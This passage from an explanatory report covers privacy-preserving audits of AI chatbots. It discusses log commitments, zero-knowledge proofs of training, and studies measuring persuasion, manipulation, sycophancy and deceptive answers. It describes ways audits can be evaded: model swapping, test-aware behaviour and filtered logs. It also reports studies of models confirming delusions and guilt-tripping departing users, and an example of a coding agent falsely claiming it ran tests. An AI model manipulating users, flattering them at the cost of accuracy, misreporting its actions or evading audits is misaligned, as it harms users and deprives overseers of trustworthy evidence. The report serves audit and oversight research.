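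If a scan finds something, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. This contains the type of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the suspicious transcripts, but no prompts or replies, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi). The customer's security staff review the transcripts and report back. Anthropic also gets an alert, but can't open the conversations behind it.

OpenAI's equivalent is Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

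| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | The customer's cloud account | The customer's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's storage under keys that only the customer holds |
| What the AI company sees | An alert and monitoring data without content | The category and severity of an alert |
| Who investigates | The customer, who reports back | The customer, who can share content with OpenAI to appeal or explain |

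OpenAI makes one exception, for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. It keeps these for human review because US law requires companies to report such material. The exception is easy to defend, but it means that people at OpenAI can see some of what customers send.

Both systems protect businesses, and neither is designed for an outside auditor. Anthropic's logs can include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and replies, but even the customer's own staff can't read the stored format directly, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). A bank that wanted to let an auditor study its employees' conversations might need a separate copy.

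The logs also have gaps. They cover requests through Anthropic's main programming interface, but not automatically uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions with the agents that Anthropic hosts. Thirty days of logs can't show how a relationship changes over three months. The scans look for cyberattacks, biological weapons, stolen credentials and agents that exceed their instructions, so a customer that gets no alerts still doesn't know whether Claude flatters its staff.

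Even for the misuse it targets, the system's accuracy will be hard to measure. Suppose customers investigate 100 alerts and confirm 90 of them. If they report honestly, Anthropic learns that about 10% of its alerts are false, but a company may be reluctant to confirm an alert when the culprit is one of its own employees. Nobody would know how many attacks the scans missed, because reading the conversations that caused no alert would require the customers' permission.

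Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the more than 100 companies Anthropic consulted on the design were a self-selected group of large buyers. They asked for control over who reads their data and got it. Under the 30-day rule they objected to, Anthropic logs each time a reviewer opens retained data, and the reviewer can't alter the log. An outside auditor could ask for that log to check how often staff looked and why. The new system is more private, but its records are spread over hundreds of customers' accounts, so the auditor would have to ask each customer for permission.

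### Auditing the behaviour of a sealed service

A service can keep its privacy promise and still manipulate its users. If a companion app ran entirely inside enclaves, a reviewer could establish that no employee had ever read a conversation, yet the app could still be pleading with users to stay every night. Attestation would confirm that this manipulative version was the one the company had published.

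An auditor could still use test accounts, which work equally well on sealed and open services. To study real conversations, she would need help from someone allowed to read them. Users could donate their chats if their devices keep a copy. A business customer could run her program on its own logs with a tool like PySyft, though customers who suspect a problem with their own staff might be the least willing to take part.

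She could also ask the company to add a small program inside the enclave that checks each conversation for attempts to stop the user leaving, counts them, and releases only a noisy monthly total. Tetali, an OpenAI employee, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, enclaves and attestation can support strong safeguards as well as privacy. The companies' misuse scanners already release a signal while withholding the content, so a counter for manipulation would not need a new kind of technology.

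Users might reasonably dislike the idea, because a program that counts goodbyes could, with a few changes, count people who criticise the government. The company should therefore publish the detector's code and say exactly what leaves the enclave. Any change to the code would change the hash, so users' devices could refuse to connect to a server running a version that no outsider had reviewed.

The auditor would still need the detector's error rate, which she could not measure on the sealed conversations. But she could run the same program, confirmed by its hash, on donated chats and conversations from her own test accounts, which she can read to check for mistakes. The error rate might still be different on the private conversations.

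## Checking that the system and records shown are the real ones

Even an accurate detector gives a wrong answer if the company runs it on the wrong conversations, and tests of the wrong model are just as misleading. An auditor who can't read the records is less likely to notice, so she needs another way to check that they are genuine and complete.

### How the evidence can mislead

The company could give the auditor a different model from the one its customers use. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a company has a motive to swap models if the version that sells best isn't the one that does best in an audit. For example, a companion app that pleads with users to stay may keep more of them, but a politer version would pass the audit. The models can also differ without any intent to deceive, because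 developers update their products often and the auditor may have tested an older version.

The company could also serve the real model but make it behave better for test accounts. Volkswagen did something similar with software that recognised official emissions tests from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, and let the car pollute more the rest of the time. Bucknall and colleagues note that an AI company could cheat more easily, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

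Records can mislead in similar ways. A company that must give an auditor 250,000 random conversations could draw 300,000 and drop the 50,000 that look worst. Logs can also have gaps, as the researchers in the Hugging Face inquiry found when they had to ask for missing transcripts. Gaps don't prove bad faith, since a logging system can fail for an afternoon, but accidental gaps distort the results just as much as deliberate ones.

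The experiment on falsified responses showed that an auditor has little chance of detecting a substituted answer from outputs alone. It helps to make the company commit to its model and records before it knows what the auditor will check.

### Why the auditor needs secrets too

Companies want to protect their models, but Bucknall and colleagues argue that auditors need privacy just as much. They define a *mutual privacy problem* as a situation in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep secret. If P is what a party wants to keep private and R is what it requires from the other, the problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

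P(company) ∩ R(auditor) and P(auditor) ∩ R(company)

An auditor may need the model's weights, while the company may want to watch her work to make sure she stays within the agreed limits. The company would then see her test questions.

Besides training the model on her questions, the company could exploit her scoring method. If she judges a harm detector only by the share of harmful chats it catches, the company can make it flag every chat and score 100%. If she counts only guilt-inducing replies to goodbyes, the company could train its chatbot to plead one message earlier, before the user says goodbye.

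Outside evaluators commonly reach a model through an API that the developer runs, so the developer could record every question. Some developers offer not to retain data, but Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether evaluators get this option or could verify that the developer does so. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles for testing AI, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one because OpenAI could have recorded the puzzles.

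When test questions are secret, outsiders can't judge whether they are any good, an objection that Bucknall and colleagues find compelling. They suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators, and that evaluators could be more open about less sensitive tests. An auditor could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of her questions before the audit and the questions themselves afterwards. Readers could then confirm that she hadn't changed them to get the result she wanted, though she would need new questions for the next audit.

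Keeping an auditor's tests secret from the company also excludes the people who know the model best. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic's staff realised that they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour if they had known its methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a company can tell an auditor more about the model without seeing her tests, even if she then has to rediscover some things. That is a good answer for an audit of manipulation, where the company has a reason to look good, but a weaker one for tests of a model's most dangerous capabilities, because an auditor without expert help may underestimate them.

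One remedy is a neutral intermediary who sees both sides' secrets. This requires no new technology, but both sides must trust the intermediary. Secure enclaves can hide both the tests and the weights, although an early trial still revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. A simpler first step would be to give each model version an arbitrary ID, so that the auditor can check that users get the version she tested. The ID reveals nothing about the model, but without attestation she still has to trust the company to label versions honestly.

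### Proving a result about hidden data

A company can prove that it calculated an audit result correctly without showing anyone the data. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues built a system for this called ZkAudit (*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, 2024).

1. The company publishes a fingerprint of each training record. This is called a commitment, because it ties the company to the record without revealing it.
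2. The company trains the model and creates a zero-knowledge proof for each training step. It also publishes a fingerprint of the final weights. The proofs show that these weights came from the committed data.
3. The auditor sends an audit function, which is the calculation she wants, such as the share of training images that closely resemble a photographer's work.
4. The company runs the function on the committed data and weights, then publishes the answer with a proof that it did so correctly.
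5. Anyone can check the proof without the company's help.

To create a proof, the company turns the calculation into equations. For example, to prove that *c* is the larger of two hidden numbers *a* and *b*, it shows that (*c* − *a*)(*c* − *b*) = 0, which means *c* equals one of them, and that neither *c* − *a* nor *c* − *b* is negative. A neural network needs a huge number of such equations. The proof system encodes them as polynomials, and a verifier can confirm that they hold without seeing the hidden numbers.

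Creating a proof takes much longer than checking it. For MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters, proving one training step on a single image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. For a small film recommender, proving a training step took 3 to 24 seconds.

| Audit with ZkAudit | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
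| Where the recommender ranks a film, to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Whether any of about 1,000 training images resemble a copyrighted one | $108 |
| How recommendations change if the company trains the model differently | $8,456 |

The last audit costs the most because the company has to prove two complete training runs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare its cost with the $13 million that an S&P 500 company pays on average for a financial audit. This comparison makes the last audit look cheaper than it is, because a financial audit covers a whole company and this one covers a small film recommender.

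ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, though not its weights, and the company can see the audit function. ZkAudit also can't detect false data, so a company that commits to an invented log can still produce a valid proof about it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues accept that an auditor needs separate evidence that the input is valid.

### A receipt for each answer

A person who complains about one answer needs to know that the company is investigating the model that produced it. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes Arc, which gives her a cryptographic receipt. It contains fingerprints of the training data, the model, her question and the answer, along with signatures or proofs that connect them.

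If she later asks for an audit, the company and anyone who supplied training data must provide the same model and data again. If any of these inputs doesn't match the receipt, the protocol identifies who provided that input. The audit could then test, for example, whether the model would have treated a similar person differently. Arc runs audits by secure multi-party computation, so the data stay private only if at least one of the computers is honest. Some faster versions require most of the computers to be honest.

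To check for a match without revealing the data, Arc treats the numbers x₁, x₂, …, x_d as the coefficients of a polynomial:

g(B) = x₁B + x₂B² + … + x_dB^d

The computers evaluate the polynomial at a random point and check the result against the original commitment. Two different sets of data would almost never give the same value at that point. A random number added to the result prevents the value from revealing anything.

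This check is much faster than recomputing an ordinary fingerprint inside the private computation. The figures below are for computers that follow the protocol and share a fast local network.

| Model | Parameters | Private training | Extra time with Arc | Extra time with a standard fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income predictor | 3,000 | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 545 seconds |
| Digit reader | 431,000 | 123 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours |
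| Image classifier | 3.9 million | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours |
| BERT, a language model | 85 million | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days |

Lycklama and colleagues partly extrapolated the figures for BERT. The receipts add little time, but the private training is very slow, taking 5.4 days for a single pass over 2,500 examples. A chatbot company would train its model in the normal way instead, and Arc would then require a separate proof of training.

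### Where proofs for large language models stand

Proving how a company trained a large language model is still impractical. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is substantially harder to prove than a single answer because it takes a long time, often involves randomness and requires far more computation. Kaizen, an earlier system, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters.

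*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by proving only how the finished model performs. The company commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the company proves the model's score on them.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a company that knew the test cases in advance could fit its model to them and obtain a valid certificate, even though the cryptography worked correctly. The model scored over 99% on those cases but under 30% on new cases of the same kind. The researchers judged six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable, although some of the papers gave too little detail for a firm verdict. The remedy is to use fresh test data that is independent of both the model and its training data.

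Liang and colleagues report that producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes roughly two minutes per billion parameters, but the company has to do it only once for each version of the model.

These times are less reliable than they look because they add up separate measurements of the main operations on artificial inputs and do not come from a complete proof. The texts were also only 512 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and three months of nightly conversations would be much longer. Even the open models in the lie-detection experiment were larger than any of the models timed here.

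By default, the score measures the probability the model assigns to a given text. An auditor could test how likely "please don't leave me" is after a goodbye, but she would miss any pleading she hadn't thought to test. The certificate also doesn't show that users get the certified model. To show that, the company would have to prove that each answer came from the committed weights. At anything like these speeds, it couldn't prove every answer, but an auditor could ask for proofs of a few, chosen at random after the company had sent them.

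### A single release of stand-in data

The scheme in *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) is much simpler but offers no proof. A company releases one set of artificial or noisy records, and the auditor calculates everything from those.

Auditors who use test accounts often don't know what the real customers are like, and the scheme addresses this problem. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained a model on Californians to predict who earned more than $50,000. The gap between the sexes in its predictions was 0.01. When they tested it on people from other states, their estimates of the gap were wrong by about 0.13 on average. An auditor using data from any of six states, including Utah, would have called the model unfair under a common limit of 0.2.

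With P2NIA, the auditor tells the company how many records she wants and which group she is concerned about. The company runs its model on its own customer records. It then either adds noise to each record or trains a generator to produce artificial records with similar statistics, and releases the result once. In tests on two sets of US census data, this gave accurate estimates of group fairness from a modest number of records, while a simulated black-box audit converged to a wrong value. But the simulated auditor chose each characteristic uniformly from its possible values, and a competent auditor would do better.

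Most of the results also use an ε of 10, which is weak protection. In the noisy version, a column with *k* possible values keeps its true value with probability

p = e^ε ÷ (e^ε + *k* − 1)

For a yes-or-no column, this is more than 99.99%. Unless the company splits the privacy budget between columns, the noisy records are almost identical to the real ones. Smaller values of ε protected people better but made the fairness estimates less accurate.

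The auditor also has to trust that the company ran the deployed model, included all its customers and left the model's decisions unchanged, because nothing proves it. The company knows which group she is concerned about, so a dishonest one would know which decisions to alter. The artificial version of the data deliberately preserves the relationship between that group, the true outcomes and the model's decisions. This should prevent the loss of disparities that Zaccour and colleagues found in synthetic data, but only for the group she named in advance.

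### Checking a log at random

A company can also commit to its conversation log. It computes a fingerprint of each conversation, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Once the company has published the final fingerprint, any later change to a conversation is detectable. In a log of a million conversations, the company needs only about 20 other fingerprints to show that a particular conversation is in the log.

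The auditor should choose which records to check only after the company has published the fingerprint. Suppose the company had already altered 1% of the conversations, for example by replacing pleas to stay with friendly goodbyes. She picks 300 at random and compares each with a copy outside the company's control, such as one on the user's phone. The phone can compute the fingerprint itself, so nobody has to read the conversation. The probability that she finds at least one altered record is

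1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A company that alters records before publishing the log's fingerprint can't restore the originals after learning which 300 the auditor picked, because the originals wouldn't match the fingerprint. If it alters records after publication, a computer can find every change by recomputing the hash tree. The auditor can also draw her own sample from the committed log so that the company can't filter it.

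Random checks are much less likely to catch selective tampering. If only 25 of 250,000 conversations contain pleading, the company needs to alter only those 25. An auditor would have about a 3% chance of finding an altered conversation with 300 random checks, and would need about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance. She could improve her odds by focusing on users who had complained.

### Records that were never entered

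Every conversation in the tree could be genuine even if the company had left out the worst ones. The auditor can't detect this with random checks, because she can only pick from the conversations in the tree. She needs evidence from outside the log that a missing conversation took place.

The app could send the user's device a signed receipt with the conversation's fingerprint each time a chat ends. The auditor would later collect receipts from volunteers and ask the company to show that each conversation is in the tree. If 1% of conversations were missing, 300 receipts from randomly chosen users would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one omission. Without the signature, the company could claim that the user had invented the missing conversation.

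Planted test conversations are easier to arrange. The auditor chats with the product from her own accounts, saves the conversations and checks whether they appear in the log. This is a good way to find accidental gaps, such as a day when logging failed. But a company that recognises her accounts could log those conversations and still omit others, so receipts from real users are better evidence against deliberate omission.

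Users also delete chats, and a company could blame any gap in its records on user deletions. To prevent this, the company could keep each deleted conversation's fingerprint and deletion date in the tree, but not its text. If the company says that a volunteer deleted a chat, the auditor can ask the volunteer whether she did.

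## Measuring persuasion and manipulation

Even a complete and genuine log shows only what a chatbot and its users wrote to each other, not whether the chatbot changed anyone's mind. To find that out, an auditor first has to decide what kind of influence to look for, because each kind needs different evidence.

### Persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does. Suppose a lonely woman asks a chatbot whether she should go to a friend's party, and it gives her reasons to stay at home. If she stays, the chatbot may have persuaded her, but she might have stayed at home anyway. To demonstrate persuasion, the auditor therefore has to measure people's beliefs or actions and compare them with those of similar people who did not have the conversation.

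If the chatbot instead tells her that it will be hurt by her leaving, it is trying to manipulate her. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The paper separates the harm of the process, which occurs even if the attempt fails, from the harm of the outcome, which occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. The chatbot's messages can be enough to establish an attempt, but showing that it worked requires the same kind of comparison as measuring persuasion. Proving a breach of the EU's AI Act requires further evidence, because Article 5 bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

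Sycophancy is agreement or flattery that pleases the user but makes the answer less accurate. If the woman says that her friends invited her out of pity and the chatbot agrees without evidence, it is sycophantic, but it hasn't changed her mind. To detect sycophancy, the auditor needs either to know the truth or to compare the answers given to people with opposite views. If another user describes the same invitation cheerfully and the chatbot tells her that her friends must miss her, its answers depend on the user's mood and not on the facts.

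### Experiments with people who agree to take part

An auditor can measure persuasion without private logs by recruiting volunteers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did this for the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first published in June 2026. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. The researchers registered their plans for all four experiments in advance.

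In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, because people's answers can shift when they are asked the same question twice, even if no one has argued with them.

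| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

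The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It replied almost instantly and averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters took about 95 seconds and averaged 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

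In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence relative to the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence. A real donation is better evidence of persuasion than a stated opinion, although people may be more careful with larger sums.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They had not preregistered this follow-up. They also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment. An audit that measured opinions only at the end of a chat would greatly overstate the lasting change.

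The experiments show that AI can persuade people, but they provide much less evidence about manipulation. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade with information, and some of that information was false. Participants were poor at noticing this, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that it had lied or made things up. An auditor therefore can't rely on people to report whether a chatbot misled them.

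### Testing manipulation directly

Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The nine studies covered public policy, investments and health supplements. They randomly assigned participants to one of three groups:

- Some chatted with a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting a risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative techniques.
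- Others chatted with a model that had the same kind of goal but no instructions to manipulate, and orders not to deceive.
- The control group read cards with arguments that favoured one side.

The control differs from the one in the Oxford study. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows what a chat adds to one-sided reading, which may be much less than the chat's total effect.

The chats had the clearest effect on investments. People who chatted with the model were more likely than the control group to strengthen their views, switch sides or stake bonus money on their choice. On public policy, the chats changed more beliefs and led more people to agree to sign a petition, but had no detectable effect on donations. On health, people who talked to the model without manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their views than those who read the cards. Results from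 India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so findings from an audit of American users may not apply elsewhere.

In the policy chats, a language model checked each reply for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model without those instructions. Yet the two models did not differ detectably in how many people they persuaded. An auditor would miss this difference in behaviour by counting only successful persuasion, but might assume that the more manipulative model had done more damage if they counted only the techniques.

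Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less likely to change their minds in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt. This doesn't prove that guilt backfires, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the individual techniques. The model may have used guilt mostly on people who were already resisting.

Ethics limits what such experiments can test, because researchers cannot deliberately cause serious harm. The charities and supplements were invented, and the researchers explained this to participants afterwards. They left companionship, romance and mental health for future work, though these settings matter most to an auditor concerned about lonely users.

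### How many people a trial needs

Suppose the auditor wants to detect a 3-point shift on a 100-point scale, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 25, meaning that they typically differ from the average by about that much. She accepts a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which is known as 80% power. With two groups of equal size, the number of people she needs in each is

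n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 3² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-positive risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Measuring beliefs before the chat as well as after it greatly reduces the number of participants needed. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first cuts the number to about 560 per group.

Detecting small effects takes large samples, because halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. In the Oxford study's follow-up months later, the AI was 1.5 points more persuasive than the human persuaders. Detecting a difference that small would take about 4,360 people per group without the adjustment.

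Effects that occur only in vulnerable people are even harder to detect in a general sample. If a chatbot shifts lonely people's views by 3 points and nobody else's, and one participant in ten is lonely, the average shift is 0.3 points. The auditor would need about 109,000 people per group to detect it. If she recruited only lonely people, she would again need 1,090 per group.

As with logs, the auditor should count people rather than conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues did not calculate a sample size in advance but aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each type of human persuader, as many as they could afford. Many participants had several conversations, which the researchers allowed for in their analysis.

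### Scoring replies with a benchmark

A cheaper method is to send a model prepared prompts and have another model label the replies. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, adapted the idea of dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they did not intend, such as a subscription that is hard to cancel. Their benchmark has 660 prompts in six categories:

- **Brand bias:** favouring the developer's own products.
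- **User retention:** fostering a sense of friendship that may keep people coming back.
- **Sycophancy:** being even slightly untruthful to reinforce the user's beliefs.
- **Anthropomorphism:** presenting the chatbot as a person.
- **Harmful generation:** producing dangerous or harmful content.
- **Sneaking:** changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it.

The researchers wrote some prompts by hand and used language models to generate more. They collected one reply to each prompt from each of 14 models. Three of these models judged whether each reply, including their own, showed the pattern. All 14 models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current products, but the disagreements between the judges are still instructive.

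| Judge | Average rate across the six patterns | Rate of user retention | Rate of sycophancy | Agreement with people on sycophancy (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32% | 49% | 4% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43% | 73% | 8% | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 77% | 13% | 0.73 |

The judges broadly agreed on which models were worse, but the average rate of misbehavior was 1.5 times as high when GPT-4o was the judge as when Claude was. A benchmark like this is therefore better for comparing models than for measuring how often any of them misbehaves.

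To check the judges, three people labelled 1,680 replies. Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini agreed with people on 89% of the labels for sycophancy, but its kappa was only 0.27. This is because sycophancy was rare, so two judges who nearly always answered "no" would agree about 85% of the time by chance. Overall, the judges' kappas were between 0.70 and 0.75. They were at least 0.90 for harmful content, 0.62 to 0.72 for user retention, and below 0.50 for brand bias.

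Even if raters agreed perfectly, a reply they labelled a dark pattern would not necessarily be manipulative. In one user-retention prompt, someone who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to asks the chatbot to be a friend. A kind answer could be labelled a dark pattern, even though the user asked for kindness and the answer need not bypass her judgement.

Kran and colleagues also left out confirmshaming, which means making people feel guilty for declining something. They considered it hard to measure and rare in chatbots, but the audit of companion apps found something very similar when users said goodbye. To test for it, an auditor would have to write her own prompts and try them in the app itself.

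### Rates in private conversations

Only records of real use can show how often such behaviour reaches users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to study 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for "situational disempowerment", in which a conversation makes someone's beliefs less accurate, or leads to judgements or actions that don't reflect their own values.

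A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for disempowerment, from none to severe. They then looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user who regretted following Claude's advice.

| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
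| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The last column includes conversations with only moderate potential. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

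None of these figures measures how often Claude manipulates users. Someone who asks Claude to write every message to her boyfriend may be giving up too much control, but Claude hasn't tricked her into it. An auditor can learn more from the study about sycophancy. Distorted beliefs most often arose because Claude endorsed what users already thought, and only rarely because it invented something. In some conversations, Claude replied "CONFIRMED" when users claimed to be victims of a conspiracy.

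The classifier was checked only lightly for such rare behaviour. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Claude's rating matched exactly in 74% of cases and was within one level in 96%. The sample deliberately included many severe cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often Claude wrongly labelled ordinary conversations. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If Claude had wrongly rated just 1 in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, about 750 of those would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

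Anthropic was also studying itself. Two of the four researchers worked there, the company's models did the rating, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the same conversations. But the study reports findings that are awkward for the company, and the researchers published their prompts and rating scales, which an outside auditor could use on donated chats.

### Why logs rarely show an effect

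Auditors can seldom tell from logs what someone believes a month after a conversation. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so if a user sent a message that Claude had written, lost a friend over it and never mentioned the loss in the same chat, they would have missed the harm. They therefore consider their rates of actual disempowerment a probable lower bound, though this holds only if false alarms are rare.

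Users' immediate reactions can also mislead auditors. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. A person who believes something false but flattering has no reason to complain, so an auditor can't treat user satisfaction as evidence that a chatbot is harmless.

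The link between Claude's warmth and users' mood in Anthropic's pilot with Oxford doesn't show that either caused the other. The topic alone could explain it, because a conversation about a wedding speech is likely to be more cheerful on both sides than one about an unpaid tax bill. To measure the effect of warmth, Anthropic would have to give a warmer version of Claude to randomly chosen users and compare their moods with those of everyone else.

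Changes over time raise a similar problem. The potential for disempowerment in the rated conversations rose during 2025, around the time Anthropic released two new models. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to the models, because it was gradual and the kinds of people who rated their conversations may have changed.

### When private details do the persuading

Suppose a chatbot remembers that a user's father died of a stroke, and tells her that he would have wanted her to buy a particular supplement. If software removes all mention of the father from the transcript to protect her privacy, an auditor sees an ordinary product recommendation. Replacing those mentions with a generic label such as "family event" would show that the chatbot used something personal, but not how cruelly it did so.

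Clustering could also hide the pattern, because the chatbot might put the same pressure on another user through her debts and on a third through her divorce. A fixed question would work better, such as whether the chatbot used a personal detail to push the user towards something she had not asked for. The company could use its system to answer that question from the original text.

A count still wouldn't show whether personal details make the pressure more effective. Akbulut and colleagues cite conflicting research on this. In a 2024 study, Matz and colleagues found that messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than generic ones, whereas a 2025 study led by Hackenburg found only small effects. The two teams may have personalised their messages differently.

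An auditor could test whether personal data makes a chatbot more persuasive by recruiting volunteers who agree to share their details. For each volunteer, the auditor would randomly give the chatbot that person's own profile, another volunteer's profile or no profile. If people were persuaded more when the chatbot had their own profile than when it had a stranger's, the likely reason would be the match itself rather than the chatbot having more to talk about. Auditors can use invented users to check whether a chatbot tries to exploit a bereavement, but they need real people to measure whether the attempt persuades anyone.

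Publishing the evidence is also difficult. Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 example conversations and their measurements from the rest, but withheld the other transcripts because these often contained personal data and someone could have used them to train more persuasive models. Other researchers can therefore check the statistics but not most of the conversations behind them.

### The strongest design for each kind of access

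An auditor can run a randomised trial on a public chatbot without the company's help. With more access, she can study longer relationships between users and the chatbot, and test the product people actually use.

| Access | Strongest design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Pairs of simulated users who differ in one detail, with people checking a sample of the labels | Shows attempts, not effects on people |
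| Public product and volunteers | Random assignment to the chatbot or a neutral chat, with beliefs measured before, after and months later | Volunteers may not behave like ordinary users |
| Direct access to the model | The same trial, with randomly varied instructions to the model | The app may behave differently |
| Donated chats | Regular questionnaires that the auditor matches to the dates of the chats | A change in mood may have altered the chats, not the other way round |
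| Totals from company logs | A fixed question about attempts, asked before and after an update | Rarely shows later beliefs |
| The company's full cooperation | Random assignment of consenting users to two versions of the product, with surveys linked to their use in a data clean room | Excludes people who refuse |

With the company's full cooperation, the auditor could test whether pleas to stay affect lonely users over several months. If the app already uses such pleas, the company could switch them off for a random half of the volunteers, so the trial would expose no one to a new harm. The auditor would then compare how lonely the two halves felt and how often they saw their friends. About 69% of the participants in the first three Oxford experiments answered the follow-up survey. At that rate, the auditor would need to start with about 1,580 people per group to have 1,090 left at the end.

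## Detecting deceptive answers

To detect deception, an auditor compares what the system told the user with the facts, a record of what the system did, or evidence of what the model itself represented as true. Unlike measuring persuasion, this doesn't require finding out what people believe. Some of the material used for comparison is much more private than the rest.

### Three kinds of deceptive answer

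Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a fault in a clinic's booking software. The agent replies that the clinic's date library handles leap years, that it ran the tests and they all passed, and that it is confident the fix is safe.

Suppose a coding agent says that a library handles leap years, that it ran the tests, and that it is confident in its fix. The auditor can check the first claim against public documentation, but a false claim doesn't by itself show deception, because the model may have been wrong. If no tests ran, the agent misreported its own actions, and the record of its tool calls will show this. The claim of confidence is deceptive if the model had worked out that the fix would probably break something, even if the fix happened to work. Neither the documentation nor the tool record can settle this, because it depends on what the model represented as true.

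| Kind of deceptive answer | Evidence | Private data the check has to process |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Outside facts | The claim, and enough of the conversation to understand it |
| False report of what the system did | Tool calls and their results | Files, messages and web pages that the agent opened, including other people's |
| Statement that contradicts what the model represents as true | The model's written reasoning or its activations | Potentially anything in the conversation |

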